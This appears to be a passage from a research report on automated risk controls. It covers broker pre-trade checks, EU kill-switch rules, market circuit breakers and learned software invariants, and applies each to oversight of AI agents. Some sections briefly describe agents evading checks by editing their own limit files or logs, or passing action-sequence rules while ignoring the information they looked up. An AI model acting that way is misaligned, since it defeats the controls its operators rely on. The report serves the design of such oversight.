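### Erroneous and duplicate orders

The broker must also reject orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The SEC's example of a typing error is an order for 2,000 shares at $2 entered as 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so only a comparison with the market price, not a limit on order value, would catch the mistake.

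These checks can apply to single orders or to all the orders in a short period. Knight needed the second kind, because its child orders looked normal one at a time. Duplicates are harder to define. Several firms complained that a customer may send the same order twice on purpose, and the SEC answered that brokers could take each customer's habits into account.

### Who controls the checks, and who signs for them

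The financial checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may use software from an independent supplier or an exchange, but not software that the customer built or maintains. Only the broker's own staff may decide to change the limits. The SEC rejected one firm's argument that customers' technology could be as good, because customers would in effect be policing themselves. Customers may still add stricter checks of their own.

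At least once a year the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Firms asked whether the chief risk officer or the compliance officer could sign instead, but the SEC wanted the most senior person to be responsible. A signature doesn't itself stop a bad order, so its value depends on what the chief executive has seen before signing. *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, lists periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certificate.

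### The European version

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets similar rules for firms that trade by algorithm. It contains the kill-switch duty described at the start of this report and is more specific than the SEC rule about what happens after a firm sends an order.

| Duty | American rule | European regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order leaves | Credit, capital, price, size, duplicates | Price, value, volume, messages, repeated executions, market and credit risk |
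| Cancelling orders already sent | No explicit duty | Immediately, for any or all unexecuted orders |
| Live monitoring | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | By the trader and an independent risk team, with alerts within five seconds |
| Overriding a block | No set procedure | For one trade, temporarily, with a check by risk staff and approval by a designated person |
| Yearly duty | Review, certified by the chief executive | Self-assessment, approved by senior management |

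The limit on repeated executions is close to the control Knight lacked. A firm must count how often a strategy has run and disable it after a preset number, until a designated employee turns it back on. If Knight had allowed 100 executions per customer order, the limit would have stopped the strategy after about 14 seconds, at the average pace of about seven executions a second. The loss by then would have been roughly $2.4 million. The order-conservation gate would have prevented the loss, but unlike a repetition counter, it requires a record of what each customer ordered.

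A firm with a kill switch must also have a policy on when to use it, a way of shutting a program down without disrupting the market, and a plan for the orders and positions left behind. It must review and test these arrangements every year. Compliance staff must be in contact at all times with whoever can operate the switch. Knight had no procedure for halting its router, and these duties would have required it to write one.

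Firms must also compare their own trading logs with the records of exchanges and brokers, in real time if those are available, so the law requires an independent signal. The five-second deadline for alerts is also useful, because Knight lost about $850,000 every five seconds on average. But an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and Citigroup's covering desk did not.

### Evidence that the rules work

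No known causal study has tested whether either set of rules reduced the number or cost of trading accidents. Such a study would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and the American deadline applied to all brokers at once, which left no comparison group. Exchanges were also introducing automatic halts for individual shares at about the same time. The most direct evidence would be the orders that firms' checks reject, but firms rarely publish those.

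The enforcement record is a poor substitute because the American cases against Knight and Goldman and the British case against Citigroup all followed accidents. They show gaps at firms where something had gone wrong and leave out firms whose checks worked. The most encouraging figure is from the Citigroup case, where automatic checks blocked more than half of the mistaken basket before trading began, although the bank might have had those checks without any rule.

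The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade for themselves under the British version of the European regulation. All ten had adequate limits that applied before orders left the firm. The weaknesses were mostly in the organisation around those limits. At some firms, nobody clearly owned the controls, compliance staff did not understand them well, or simulations covered too few market conditions. Some self-assessments left out whole parts of the regulation. The FCA demanded formal assurances of improvement from two of the firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

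The reviewers relied on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, further data and meetings, and do not describe testing the systems with bad orders. "Adequate" therefore probably means that suitable limits existed, not that anyone had seen them stop a runaway program. Still, the pattern fits the earlier cases, including Goldman's, where the circuit breakers worked but the problem was that one employee could lift them.

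### Orderly trading with the wrong aim

The SEC rule does not require a broker to check whether trading serves its purpose. Suppose a program with an inverted objective buys 100 shares at $20.02 and sells them at $20.00, ten times a second. It loses $2 each time, or $468,000 in a trading day of six and a half hours. Its prices are normal, its orders are small, and it never holds more than $2,002 of shares, so it would never reach a $1 million position limit.

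A limit of $1 million on the day's total purchases would trip after about 50 seconds, at a loss of $1,000. A strict check for duplicates might trip even sooner. But many honest trading firms also buy and sell the same share all day in similar amounts, so limits this tight would stop them too.

The SEC had good reason to leave this out. It wanted to protect brokers and the market from unaffordable or accidental orders. A broker often doesn't know what its customer is trying to achieve, and the customer is entitled to make bad trades.

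European firms have to go somewhat further. Before release, their testing must ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", and live alerts must help staff notice trading that they did not anticipate. Both duties require someone to have decided what the algorithm should do. The FCA found that many firms keep an inventory that describes each algorithm's objective. If the inventory records that a program should buy at the lowest available price, someone can write a check for that. The regulation does not specify such a check, so a firm could file the description and never compare it with the trades.

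### The same requirements for AI agents

Like the broker, a company that runs AI agents has to answer for what they do in its name. It has an advantage over the broker because it chose the agents' tasks and knows their purpose.

A company gives an AI agent the equivalent of naked access when it lets the agent hold the password to a payment service and call the service directly. The company can end this by keeping the password in separate software that checks each payment before making it.

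**Thresholds** are easy to apply to spending. Suppose a purchasing agent has a monthly budget of £10,000. It has paid for £6,000 of parts and ordered another £3,000 that suppliers have not yet billed. The gate should refuse a further order for £1,500, because the unpaid orders count towards the budget. If five copies of the agent share the budget, either one gate has to add up all their orders or each copy needs its own limit of £2,000.

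An agent that answers customers' emails has no such total. The company can limit it to 200 emails a day, which would stop a runaway loop, but one email with a confidential file attached may do more harm than the other 199 together. The company could also assign points to each type of action, say 1 for an email and 50 for deleting a record, and cap the daily total. The points would be guesses, and they would be hard to improve because the company may never find out how much harm a misdirected email did. A broker can correct its discount because it soon learns which waiting orders filled.

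Duplicate checks suit agents better than price checks because they don't need a price. If an agent orders the same part in the same quantity twice in an hour, the gate can hold the second order until someone confirms it. Duplicate messages are harder to detect because an agent can send a customer the same answer twice in different words, so the gate should compare the recipient and the task, not the wording. As in trading, some repetition will be legitimate, such as a second reminder about an unpaid bill.

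**Direct and exclusive control** is perhaps the most useful requirement to copy. An agent must not be able to change its own limits, as a programming agent could if they sit in a file it can edit. Applied strictly, the principle would also stop a company from relying only on checks built by the agent's developer. Claude Code's automatic classifier, for instance, comes from the same company as the agent it judges, so it would be a welcome extra, but the operator would still need its own gate. The developer may well understand the agent's weaknesses better than anyone, but the SEC rejected a similar argument about customers' software.

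**Regular review** has to happen more than once a year, because a company can change an agent's model, instructions or tools in an afternoon, and each change may open a way around the existing checks. The European regulation sets a better standard by requiring a review before any material change to a live trading system. That review could include the test suggested for Citigroup's controls, using known bad actions instead of bad orders.

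Certification works if the chief executive can sign a definite statement that an auditor can check, such as "Every payment passes through the gate, and the gate blocked all our test payments above the limit." No equally definite statement exists for the quality of an agent's emails. The executive could certify that staff read a random sample each week, but not that the unread emails were harmless.

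The European kill duty is also somewhat less effective when applied to AI agents. An order to buy shares may wait at an exchange for minutes or hours, so it can often still be cancelled, whereas an agent's email is gone as soon as it is sent. For its kill switch to have a similar effect, a company would have to delay the agent's actions, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. It would also have to label each action with the agent and user responsible, as European firms must do for orders, so that it could stop one faulty agent without stopping them all.

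### Supervisors' advice on agents

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) was the American regulator's first annual report to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned that agents may act beyond their authority, that their decisions may be hard to trace, and that a "misaligned or poorly designed" reward function could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets. The last warning covers both inverted and corrupted objectives, but the suggested remedies were general: monitor what agents can access, record what they do, restrict their actions, and decide where a person should be involved. FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

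In January 2026 FINRA asked its members how they were approaching agents (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026). By December its advice was more concrete. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists suggested practices that include narrow access to systems, detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and blocking agents from systems for trading, payments or changing customers' accounts. A quarter of FINRA's members now report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier.

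Other supervisors' statements are less specific. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that the SEC's examiners will look at "super intelligence threats" over the coming year. The FCA's review of trading controls does not discuss AI agents.

Keeping agents away from trading and payments is sensible because mistakes there can be very expensive, but a gate can also most easily measure what an agent is about to do in those systems. Brokers that follow this advice will use agents mainly for work that has no price or quantity to check. In FINRA's survey, the most common use of generative AI was summarising documents and extracting information. If an agent omits the most important clause from a contract summary, no threshold will trip, and the broker will find the omission only if someone compares the summary with the contract.

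## Stock-market circuit breakers

The market access rule requires each broker to have its own checks. American exchanges also have circuit breakers, which halt trading for everyone when prices move too far, whichever firm is responsible. These halts are a backstop for faults that get past the brokers' checks. Their history is also useful evidence on where to set a threshold, how long to pause and how to restart.

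### Market-wide halts and price bands

The market-wide breaker measures how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the current thresholds:

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

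Exchanges introduced the first market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges with advisers from trading firms, describes its history. The first threshold was a fall of 250 points in the Dow, then equal to 12%. By October 1997, the market had risen so much that a higher threshold of 350 points equaled only 4.5%. The breaker tripped that month, and SEC staff found little sign that trading had been in trouble. Exchanges now use percentages and recalculate the trigger levels every day. A company that limits its AI agents to a fixed number of emails has the same problem if its business grows, because normal activity could reach the limit.

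The second mechanism, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), covers individual shares. According to the LULD Plan website, it prevents trades too far above or below a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the limit is 5% for large companies and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider limits, and many limits double near the close.

Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $25 and a price band from $23.75 to $26.25. A faulty program starts selling, and the lowest asking price falls to $23.75. Exchanges will not execute a trade below that price, so the band first acts as a gate. The share then enters a *limit state* of up to 15 seconds. If buyers take everything on offer at $23.75 within that time, or the sellers withdraw, trading continues. Otherwise, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and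 can extend the pause by another five.

The 15 seconds are usually enough to avoid a pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, so roughly nine in ten limit states ended without one.

A slow fall can continue without ever triggering the bands, because the reference price follows the market down. A share that lost half a percent a minute would be down 26% after an hour without ever being 5% below its recent average. The market-wide breaker avoids this problem because it measures falls from a fixed point.

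### May 2010 and August 2015

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what is now known as the flash crash. The E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, fell 5% in about four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 pm, the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute any.

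The five-second pause came exactly at the contract's low for the day (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to supply the orders that led to the recovery. CME had an interest in crediting its own mechanism, and prices might have turned anyway. Still, five seconds could have been enough because of how the mechanism works. The software detects chains of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a preset level. Each sale can push the price down to the next order's level, and a brief pause gives buyers a chance to step in before that happens. Official advisers thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short if real news was driving the fall (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

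The market-wide breaker did not trip that afternoon, because the Dow fell about 9% and the first threshold was then 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have tripped it, since the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 pm. Some shares traded at one penny. The exchanges later lowered the threshold to 7% and moved the cut-off to 3:25 pm.

On 24 August 2015, the single-stock pauses tripped 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* attributes 1,058 of them to 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares but trade like a single stock. Other safeguards contributed by delaying the start of trading in nearly half the shares that these funds held. This made the funds hard to value, and their prices plunged.

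The market-wide breaker had the opposite problem and did not halt trading. Its index was down only 5.2%, while the largest fund tracking that index fell 7.8%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the SEC staff's findings, explains that the index still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange. At live prices, the fund's holdings were down 8%, enough to trigger a halt. Citigroup's order system had a similar flaw, as it carried on without a price. A breaker needs to check the age of its data as well as the value, and alert someone if too much of it is old.

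### China in 2016 and the halts of March 2020

China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days. It halted the market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after 7%. On its first day, 4 January 2016, prices reached the second threshold seven minutes after trading resumed. Prices reached both thresholds again on 7 January, ending the session after half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule that day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

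The American breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −8.0% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.6% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am, one second after the open | −12.2% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −9.8% |

Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities in each of the four halts, but futures trading on CME continued for about a minute longer. CME did not receive the automatic halt message, so its staff listened for the announcement on a conference call and stopped trading by hand. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 futures contracts in total during the four delays. An AI agent that works through several systems could likewise keep acting through some of them if a stop command reaches those by telephone and the others by automatic message.

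The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without doing harm, partly because prices were less volatile after trading resumed. But it had no comparable days without a halt to test this against, and its members had helped run the system they were judging. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs of a malfunction before the halts, and suggested in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the market would probably have been fine without them.

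### The magnet effect

Chen has also studied the *magnet effect*, the idea that traders rush to sell before a halt and so help to trigger it. Their fear is reasonable, because someone who cannot sell for 15 minutes, or until the next day, has to bear whatever happens in the meantime.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen even without panic. In the model, two investors disagree about a share's value. The optimist borrows money to buy more shares and adjusts the holding as prices change. While trading continues, the price is an average of the two investors' valuations, weighted by wealth. If the optimist has 90% of the wealth and values the share at $100, and the pessimist values it at $98, the price is about $99.80.

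Now suppose trading is about to stop for the day. Once it stops, the optimist can't reduce the holding if bad news arrives, and could lose more than their entire wealth. The optimist must therefore sell shares to the pessimist to repay the loan before trading stops. The pessimist will put all their wealth into the share only at $98, so the price drops to the pessimist's valuation, even though the pessimist has only a tenth of the money. The optimist expects this and so starts selling before the threshold is reached.

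An earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), calculates the size of the effect for a 5% threshold. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility at the threshold is 6%, compared with a peak of about 3.2% without a breaker. Three-quarters of the way through, it is 4.5%, because the optimist could be trapped for less of the day. The breaker makes very large daily price swings less likely and medium-sized ones more likely.

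The model leaves out the panics and faulty programs that breakers are meant to stop, so it is a better guide to their harms than to their benefits. It also keeps the market shut for the rest of the day, whereas a 15-minute halt should frighten investors less.

To test the model, the economists used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from its next threshold. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume grew, and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the magnet effect, but when the market has already fallen almost 7%, it is hard to separate traders' fear of a halt from their fear of whatever caused the fall.

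The results of other studies are mixed. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that hit their own daily price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling grew six-fold when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. But the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, found that traders tended to hold back just before the American halts of March 2020. The MWCB Working Group also rejected the magnet effect, arguing that prices kept falling after the halts and so were not drawn to 7% in particular. That argument is weak, since the theory concerns what happens before prices reach the threshold. March 2020 is not a great test for either side, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the open, which left little time for a rush.

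The case for the effect is strongest where thresholds are tight, as in China. Chen advises setting them well outside the market's normal movements and looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading, not just a fall in price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests a trigger based on volatility, which reduces the side effects in its model.

### Why the halts did not stop Knight

Circuit breakers can limit the damage from a faulty program if it moves prices far enough to trigger them. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) fed erroneous orders into a simulated market and found that halts and price limits prevented a fall about equally well when they used the same settings. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that halting a share may not improve trading in that share but helps stop trouble spreading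 to other shares.

Knight's router did not move most prices far enough to trigger a circuit breaker. According to an SEC bulletin, the exchanges were still using market-wide thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% in August 2012. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales were nearly equal, so their effects on an index would largely have cancelled out. The single-stock breakers at the time paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% in five minutes. Only a minority of the stocks Knight traded moved that far while it dominated the trading, and some of those moves may have been too slow to trigger a pause. Each pause applied to only one stock, so the router carried on trading the others and could return to the paused one five minutes later.

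The exchanges began replacing these breakers with finer price bands in April 2013. Tighter bands would have caught more of Knight's trading, but they still measure price, not quantity.

A breaker on a shared market responds to the combined effect of everyone's actions, so it trips later than a limit on the firm at fault would, and it does not identify that firm. In the 2010 crash, the original seller sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts in 13 minutes, while all investors reducing their holdings sold a net 80,000. The five-second pause stopped every buyer and seller.

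Companies can use the same kind of breaker where several AI agents share a resource. Suppose ten agents tidy one customer database, and each normally deletes 20 records an hour. A breaker pauses all deletions when the total reaches 300 in an hour. If one agent goes wrong, the other nine account for 180 deletions, so the faulty agent can delete 120 records before the breaker trips. A separate hourly limit of 40 deletions per agent would stop it much sooner and identify it.

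But suppose a bad update makes every agent delete 35 records an hour. No agent reaches its own limit, but the total of 350 trips the shared breaker. The company needs both limits, and a log of which agent made each deletion so that it can restart the sound agents first.

### When to restart

Software engineers use the name *circuit breaker* for a different device, which controls calls from one program to another. It has three states, named after an electrical circuit:

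- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** after, say, five failures in a minute, the breaker refuses all calls for 30 seconds.
- **Half-open:** the breaker lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the 30 seconds start over.

The half-open state tests whether the problem has gone away, which a simple timer does not do. The test puts only one call at risk.

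An inverted agent's calls all succeed, so the breaker has to count failed checks instead of failed calls, such as orders the purchasing program places above the lowest quote.

Stock exchanges also restart in stages. They reopen each share with an auction, which collects orders and matches them at a single price. Since October 2020, CME has reopened its share-index futures five minutes before the shares, to give traders a guide to prices. Some exchanges extended the reopening auction if its price fell outside set limits. In March 2020, exchange-traded products with this protection were less likely to be paused again soon after reopening, according to the MWCB Working Group. Differences between the products on each exchange may explain part of that.

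The main difference from markets is that a pause alone will not correct an error in an agent's objective, such as a reversed comparison. During a market halt, other traders can study the news and send new orders, so trading may resume in better shape even if nobody repairs anything. Similarly, an overloaded software service often recovers once a circuit breaker stops calls to it. When an agent's objective may be faulty, the breaker should keep the agent stopped until a person has found the cause, and only then allow a trial.

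The length of the pause also depends on who has to respond. In 2010, trading programs could send new orders within five seconds, but a person could not read an agent's log in that time. In March 2020, the exchanges opened their conference call before the index reached 7%, so the right people were already talking when the halt began. An agent's operator could similarly set an earlier alert, perhaps at 70% of the limit, to bring the right people together before a pause.

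One successful trial can rule out some faults in an agent but not others. The reversed purchasing program would fail its first trial, provided the quotes differed. A program that gets one order in ten wrong would pass a single trial 90% of the time, and requiring 29 correct orders in a row would reduce its chance of passing to below 5%. The trials must also cover every copy of the system. On the morning of Knight's failure, seven of its eight servers were working correctly, so a single trial order sent to one at random would probably have passed.

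## Invariants learned from normal software runs

Most of the checks described so far need somebody to write a rule in advance, such as "shares bought never exceed shares ordered". Programmers rely on many such rules but write down few of them. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (1999) proposed inferring the rules from recordings of the program as it runs, in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*. Their tool became known as Daikon.

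### How Daikon learns a rule

Daikon adds code at the start and end of each procedure and, in some languages, at the top of each loop. Each time the program reaches one of these points, the code records the value of every variable in use there. Daikon then checks a fixed list of candidate statements against these records, for example that a variable is constant, stays within a range or is always a multiple of some number, that one variable never exceeds another, or that three variables obey *x* = *ay* + *bz* + *c*. It drops a candidate as soon as one set of recorded values contradicts it.

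Suppose it records five calls to a payment function:

| Invoice | Paid | Days after due date | Balance before | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £120 | £120 | −2 | £5,000 | £4,880 |
| £80 | £80 | 3 | £4,880 | £4,800 |
| £200 | £200 | 1 | £4,800 | £4,600 |
| £45 | £45 | −1 | £4,600 | £4,555 |
| £310 | £310 | 2 | £4,555 | £4,245 |

The statement "the amount paid is a multiple of £40" survives three rows, and the £45 payment then rules it out. For the balances, the first three rows are enough to fix the coefficients of the linear formula, and the other two rows agree with the result:

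balance after = balance before − amount paid

Daikon also finds that the amount paid equals the invoice and never exceeds the balance. Nobody had to think of any of these rules.

Some statements survive by luck. None of the five payments went out exactly on its due date, but that may mean nothing. The recorded values run from −2 to 3, a range of six days. If values in a range of size *r* are equally likely, the University of Washington's *Negative invariant example* gives the probability that *v* of them all miss zero as

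(1 − 1/*r*)^*v*

With *r* = 6 and *v* = 5, the probability of a coincidence is 40%, so Daikon does not report the rule. After 26 payments without a zero, the probability would fall below 1%, the threshold in the 1999 experiments, and Daikon would report the rule. Ernst and colleagues recommend a much lower threshold for real use, because a tool that tests millions of candidate rules will otherwise report thousands of coincidences.

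The chance test cannot remove every accidental rule. All five payments are multiples of £5, which would happen about once in 3,000 tries if the amounts were random whole pounds, so the test would keep the rule that payments must be multiples of £5. But invoices are not random, and the first one for £112 would cause a false trip. The University of Washington tells users of Daikon that a learned rule that every input is positive may be a real requirement, or may only mean that nobody tested a negative input.

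Still, when given runs on random inputs, Daikon found every formally stated rule for the programs in two chapters of a programming textbook. For a program that adds up a list, it inferred that the result equals the sum of the elements. It also inferred that lists have between 7 and 13 elements, which was true only of the test data.

### DIDUCE: checking while the program runs

Daikon produces its list of invariants after the program has finished. *Tracking Down Software Bugs Using Automatic Anomaly Detection* (Hangal and Lam, 2002) introduced DIDUCE, a monitor that learns invariants while a Java program runs. DIDUCE starts with the strictest possible rule for each value it tracks. When a new value breaks the rule, DIDUCE issues a warning, loosens the rule to admit that value and lets the program continue.

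To keep this fast, DIDUCE records only which binary digits of a number have ever changed. Suppose a status variable has always been 0 or 1, so only its last digit has varied. A value of 2, which is 10 in binary, changes the second-last digit and triggers a warning. From then on, DIDUCE accepts 0, 1, 2 and also 3, even though 3 has never occurred.

An unexpected value after a million readings deserves more attention than one after ten. DIDUCE therefore divides the number of readings by the number of values the rule accepts, and ranks each warning by how far this ratio drops. If a new value widens a rule from two accepted values to four, the ratio falls from 500,000 to 250,000 after a million readings, but only from 5 to 2.5 after ten.

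The status variable comes from a real simulator that Sun's chip designers were already using to choose between memory systems. The code searched for a free cache location with status 0, but its author had forgotten that locations with status 2 were also free. The simulator reported no error and produced slightly wrong results. About five and a half hours into its run, DIDUCE warned of the first status of 2, with the largest drop of the day. The run produced 710 warnings about values. Of the 40 with a large drop, only this one was an error, but the programmer found several of the others informative because they showed how rare certain situations were.

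Hangal and Lam tried DIDUCE on four programs. It exposed two unknown bugs in one of them, a simulator, and helped trace known failures in all four. One programmer had spent two days on a fault in a Java security library before she used DIDUCE to find a call that had returned 74 bytes in every working run and a different number in the failing one. The programs ran 6 to 20 times slower under DIDUCE, which is acceptable for debugging but not for a trading router.

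### ClearView: repairing the program

*Automatically patching errors in deployed software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes ClearView, which uses Daikon's rules to repair a program while people are using it, without needing the source code. Two separate detectors watch for memory errors that attackers exploit and close the program when one occurs. ClearView then installs checks on the learned rules near the point of failure. If a rule holds in normal runs and breaks just before each failure, ClearView generates patches that force the rule to hold, tries them and keeps the one that works best.

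In one attack on the Firefox browser, a malicious page made it calculate a negative length for a piece of text. The length had always been at least 1 on normal pages, so the patch set it to 1 and Firefox kept running.

The American defence research agency DARPA hired an outside team to attack Firefox while ClearView protected it. The detectors blocked all ten of the team's attacks, and ClearView produced working repairs for seven, in an average of 4.9 minutes. Perkins and colleagues later obtained repairs for two more, one by searching more of the program and one by learning from more web pages. The attackers also loaded 57 ordinary pages to provoke an unnecessary patch, but ClearView produced none. Twelve pages that normally load in 5 seconds took 27 minutes to load during learning.

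ClearView had no false trips because it acts only after a detector reports a failure, never on a broken rule alone. It would therefore not respond to a silent fault, in which broken learned rules might be the only sign of a problem.

### TrainCheck: rules for training a model

TrainCheck applies learned rules to this kind of fault in the software that trains neural networks. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built it after studying 88 silent training errors (*Training with Confidence*, 2025). Their main example is BLOOM, a large language model trained on 384 graphics processors (GPUs) for three and a half months. Its developers split most of its layers across several GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of certain small layers. Because of a bug in a software library, a step that limits the size of each update ran on only the first GPU's copy, and the copies slowly diverged. The usual measures of training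 progress looked normal, and the developers found the fault after ten days, while investigating something else.

A rule that every GPU's copy of a layer must match would have caught this, but it is hard to learn. Most layers are split across GPUs, so their parts are supposed to differ. Daikon would discard the statement "these weights match" the first time it was false, and in the recordings it was false 38 times for each time it was true.

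TrainCheck instead asks when a statement holds. It works in three steps:

1. It generates candidate statements from values and events in a recorded run.
2. It sorts the recorded examples of each candidate into those where the statement held and those where it failed.
3. It looks for a condition that is true in every example where the statement held and in none where it failed. If there is no such condition, it drops the candidate.

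For BLOOM, the condition was that a flag marked the layer as not split and that the weights came from different GPUs.

The candidates are of five kinds:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Two values match | Copies of a layer on different GPUs |
| One event happens inside another | An update step changes the model's weights |
| Calls come in a fixed order | Clear the old gradients before calculating new ones |
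| A call's inputs stay the same, or always differ | Each data loader gets its own random seed |
| A call's output has a certain property | The result has the expected number format |

A gradient shows how to change each weight to improve the model's score. To save time and storage, TrainCheck records a hash of each array of numbers instead of the numbers themselves. Comparing hashes shows whether two arrays are identical, but not whether their values are large, small, positive or negative.

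The rules transfer to other programs because many training programs use the same libraries, and TrainCheck describes its rules in terms of those libraries' functions and data types. Jiang and colleagues learned the BLOOM rule from the library's official example, which ran on only two GPUs and used a different optimiser (the component that updates the weights). When they reproduced the BLOOM bug on a small scale, the faulty step first ran in the second training iteration and the rule triggered an alert in the third. A difference of one part in a hundred million between copies would have been enough to trigger it.

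### How well TrainCheck works

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one iteration of the fault taking effect. Monitors that watched for unusual changes in loss and accuracy, the usual measures of progress, together detected 2. An existing tool that checks array dimensions detected 1. TrainCheck's lead is very large, although the sample probably favors it somewhat, since at least six of the errors came from the collection its designers had studied, and they excluded poor choices of training settings.

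In one of the two errors that TrainCheck missed, a program miscalculated how many training steps to run and stopped early. The number was an ordinary Python variable, which TrainCheck does not record because doing so would slow training too much. The other error damaged the saved copy of the model without affecting training. TrainCheck also helped find six previously undiagnosed errors in public bug reports, and developers have confirmed and fixed at least three of them.

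Jiang and colleagues measured TrainCheck's false alarms on 63 programs with no known bugs. The rate stayed below 2% when TrainCheck had learned from five or six similar programs, and below 5% with two or three. These rates are low, but six programs can produce about 3,000 rules. If the rate is a share of rules, as it seems to be, 2% means up to 60 false alarms in one healthy program. The researchers cut such a list to 100 rules because checking every rule was impractical and many were redundant or concerned well-tested functions. A shorter list should also produce fewer false alarms.

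In a less tidy case, the researchers applied rules learned from one kind of model to a user's faulty program for another kind, which produced 100 alarms. About half were correct, and together they showed that the optimiser was updating the wrong set of weights. Another 26 were raised because the user's model lacked a function it was never meant to have. The researchers found these easy to dismiss because alarms with the same cause came in clusters. A gate that stopped training at the first alarm would have acted before any clusters could appear.

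Checking 100 rules usually added less than 2% to training time, although one toy model took 60% longer. Learning the rules can take up to 38 hours, but this only has to happen once, before training begins.

Learning from similar programs matters most. TrainCheck caught on average 91% of the errors it was capable of catching when it learned from two earlier runs of the same program under other settings. It caught 82% with two similar programs and 76% with five tutorials picked at random. One error involved a feature that appeared in only 1 of 15 available tutorials, so a random choice would usually have missed it.

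In *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) presented TrainCheck to engineers who run large training systems. *torchtest2* (2026) is simpler and provides ready-made sanity checks that a programmer runs with one call.

### Learning from AI agents' logs

The same method would suit the logs of AI agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works related to recording what agents do. Such records can include an agent's instructions, each tool call and its result, what the agent stored in memory, and its messages to other agents. Like the function calls that TrainCheck records, tool calls have names, inputs, outputs and an order.

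Suppose a company has logs of 500 refunds that its agent handled correctly. A learner could find that the agent always looks up the order before paying a refund, that the refund never exceeds the order's price, and that no order gets two refunds. It could learn much less from the agent's emails to customers, because their wording varies and few exact statements hold for all of them.

An agent can also satisfy rules about the sequence of its actions for the wrong reasons. One that looked up every order and ignored the answer would pass the first rule. Wang and colleagues draw a related distinction between information that influenced an agent's decision and information that justified it. A log of calls alone does not show that the information justified the decision. They also found few reports of logs that reveal tampering. If an agent can edit its own log, a learner may be studying a record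 of what the agent should have done rather than what it did.

### A faulty baseline

Learning invariants from software runs assumes that those runs were healthy. This assumption failed when Ernst and colleagues used Daikon to help them modify a 563-line text-replacement program. They expected one position marker always to be strictly below another, but Daikon reported that the two could be equal. In some of the test runs, a search pattern had overflowed a 100-character array without the program reporting an error. Including these runs had loosened the learned rule enough to permit the fault. The researchers removed them and learned the rules again.

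Daikon looks for invariants in recorded variables and in quantities it can calculate from them, such as the smallest and largest numbers in a list. It could learn from healthy runs of the purchasing program that the price paid equals the lowest quote. If a reversed comparison had already inverted the program's objective, Daikon would learn that the price paid equals the highest quote, and the check would then trip when somebody repaired the program.

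ClearView discards what it learned from a failed run, which is sensible, but something else has to detect the failure. A run with a silent fault looks successful, so ClearView would still learn from it. At AXA Rosenberg, the optimiser was wrong from the day it launched, so its history contained no error-free period to learn from.
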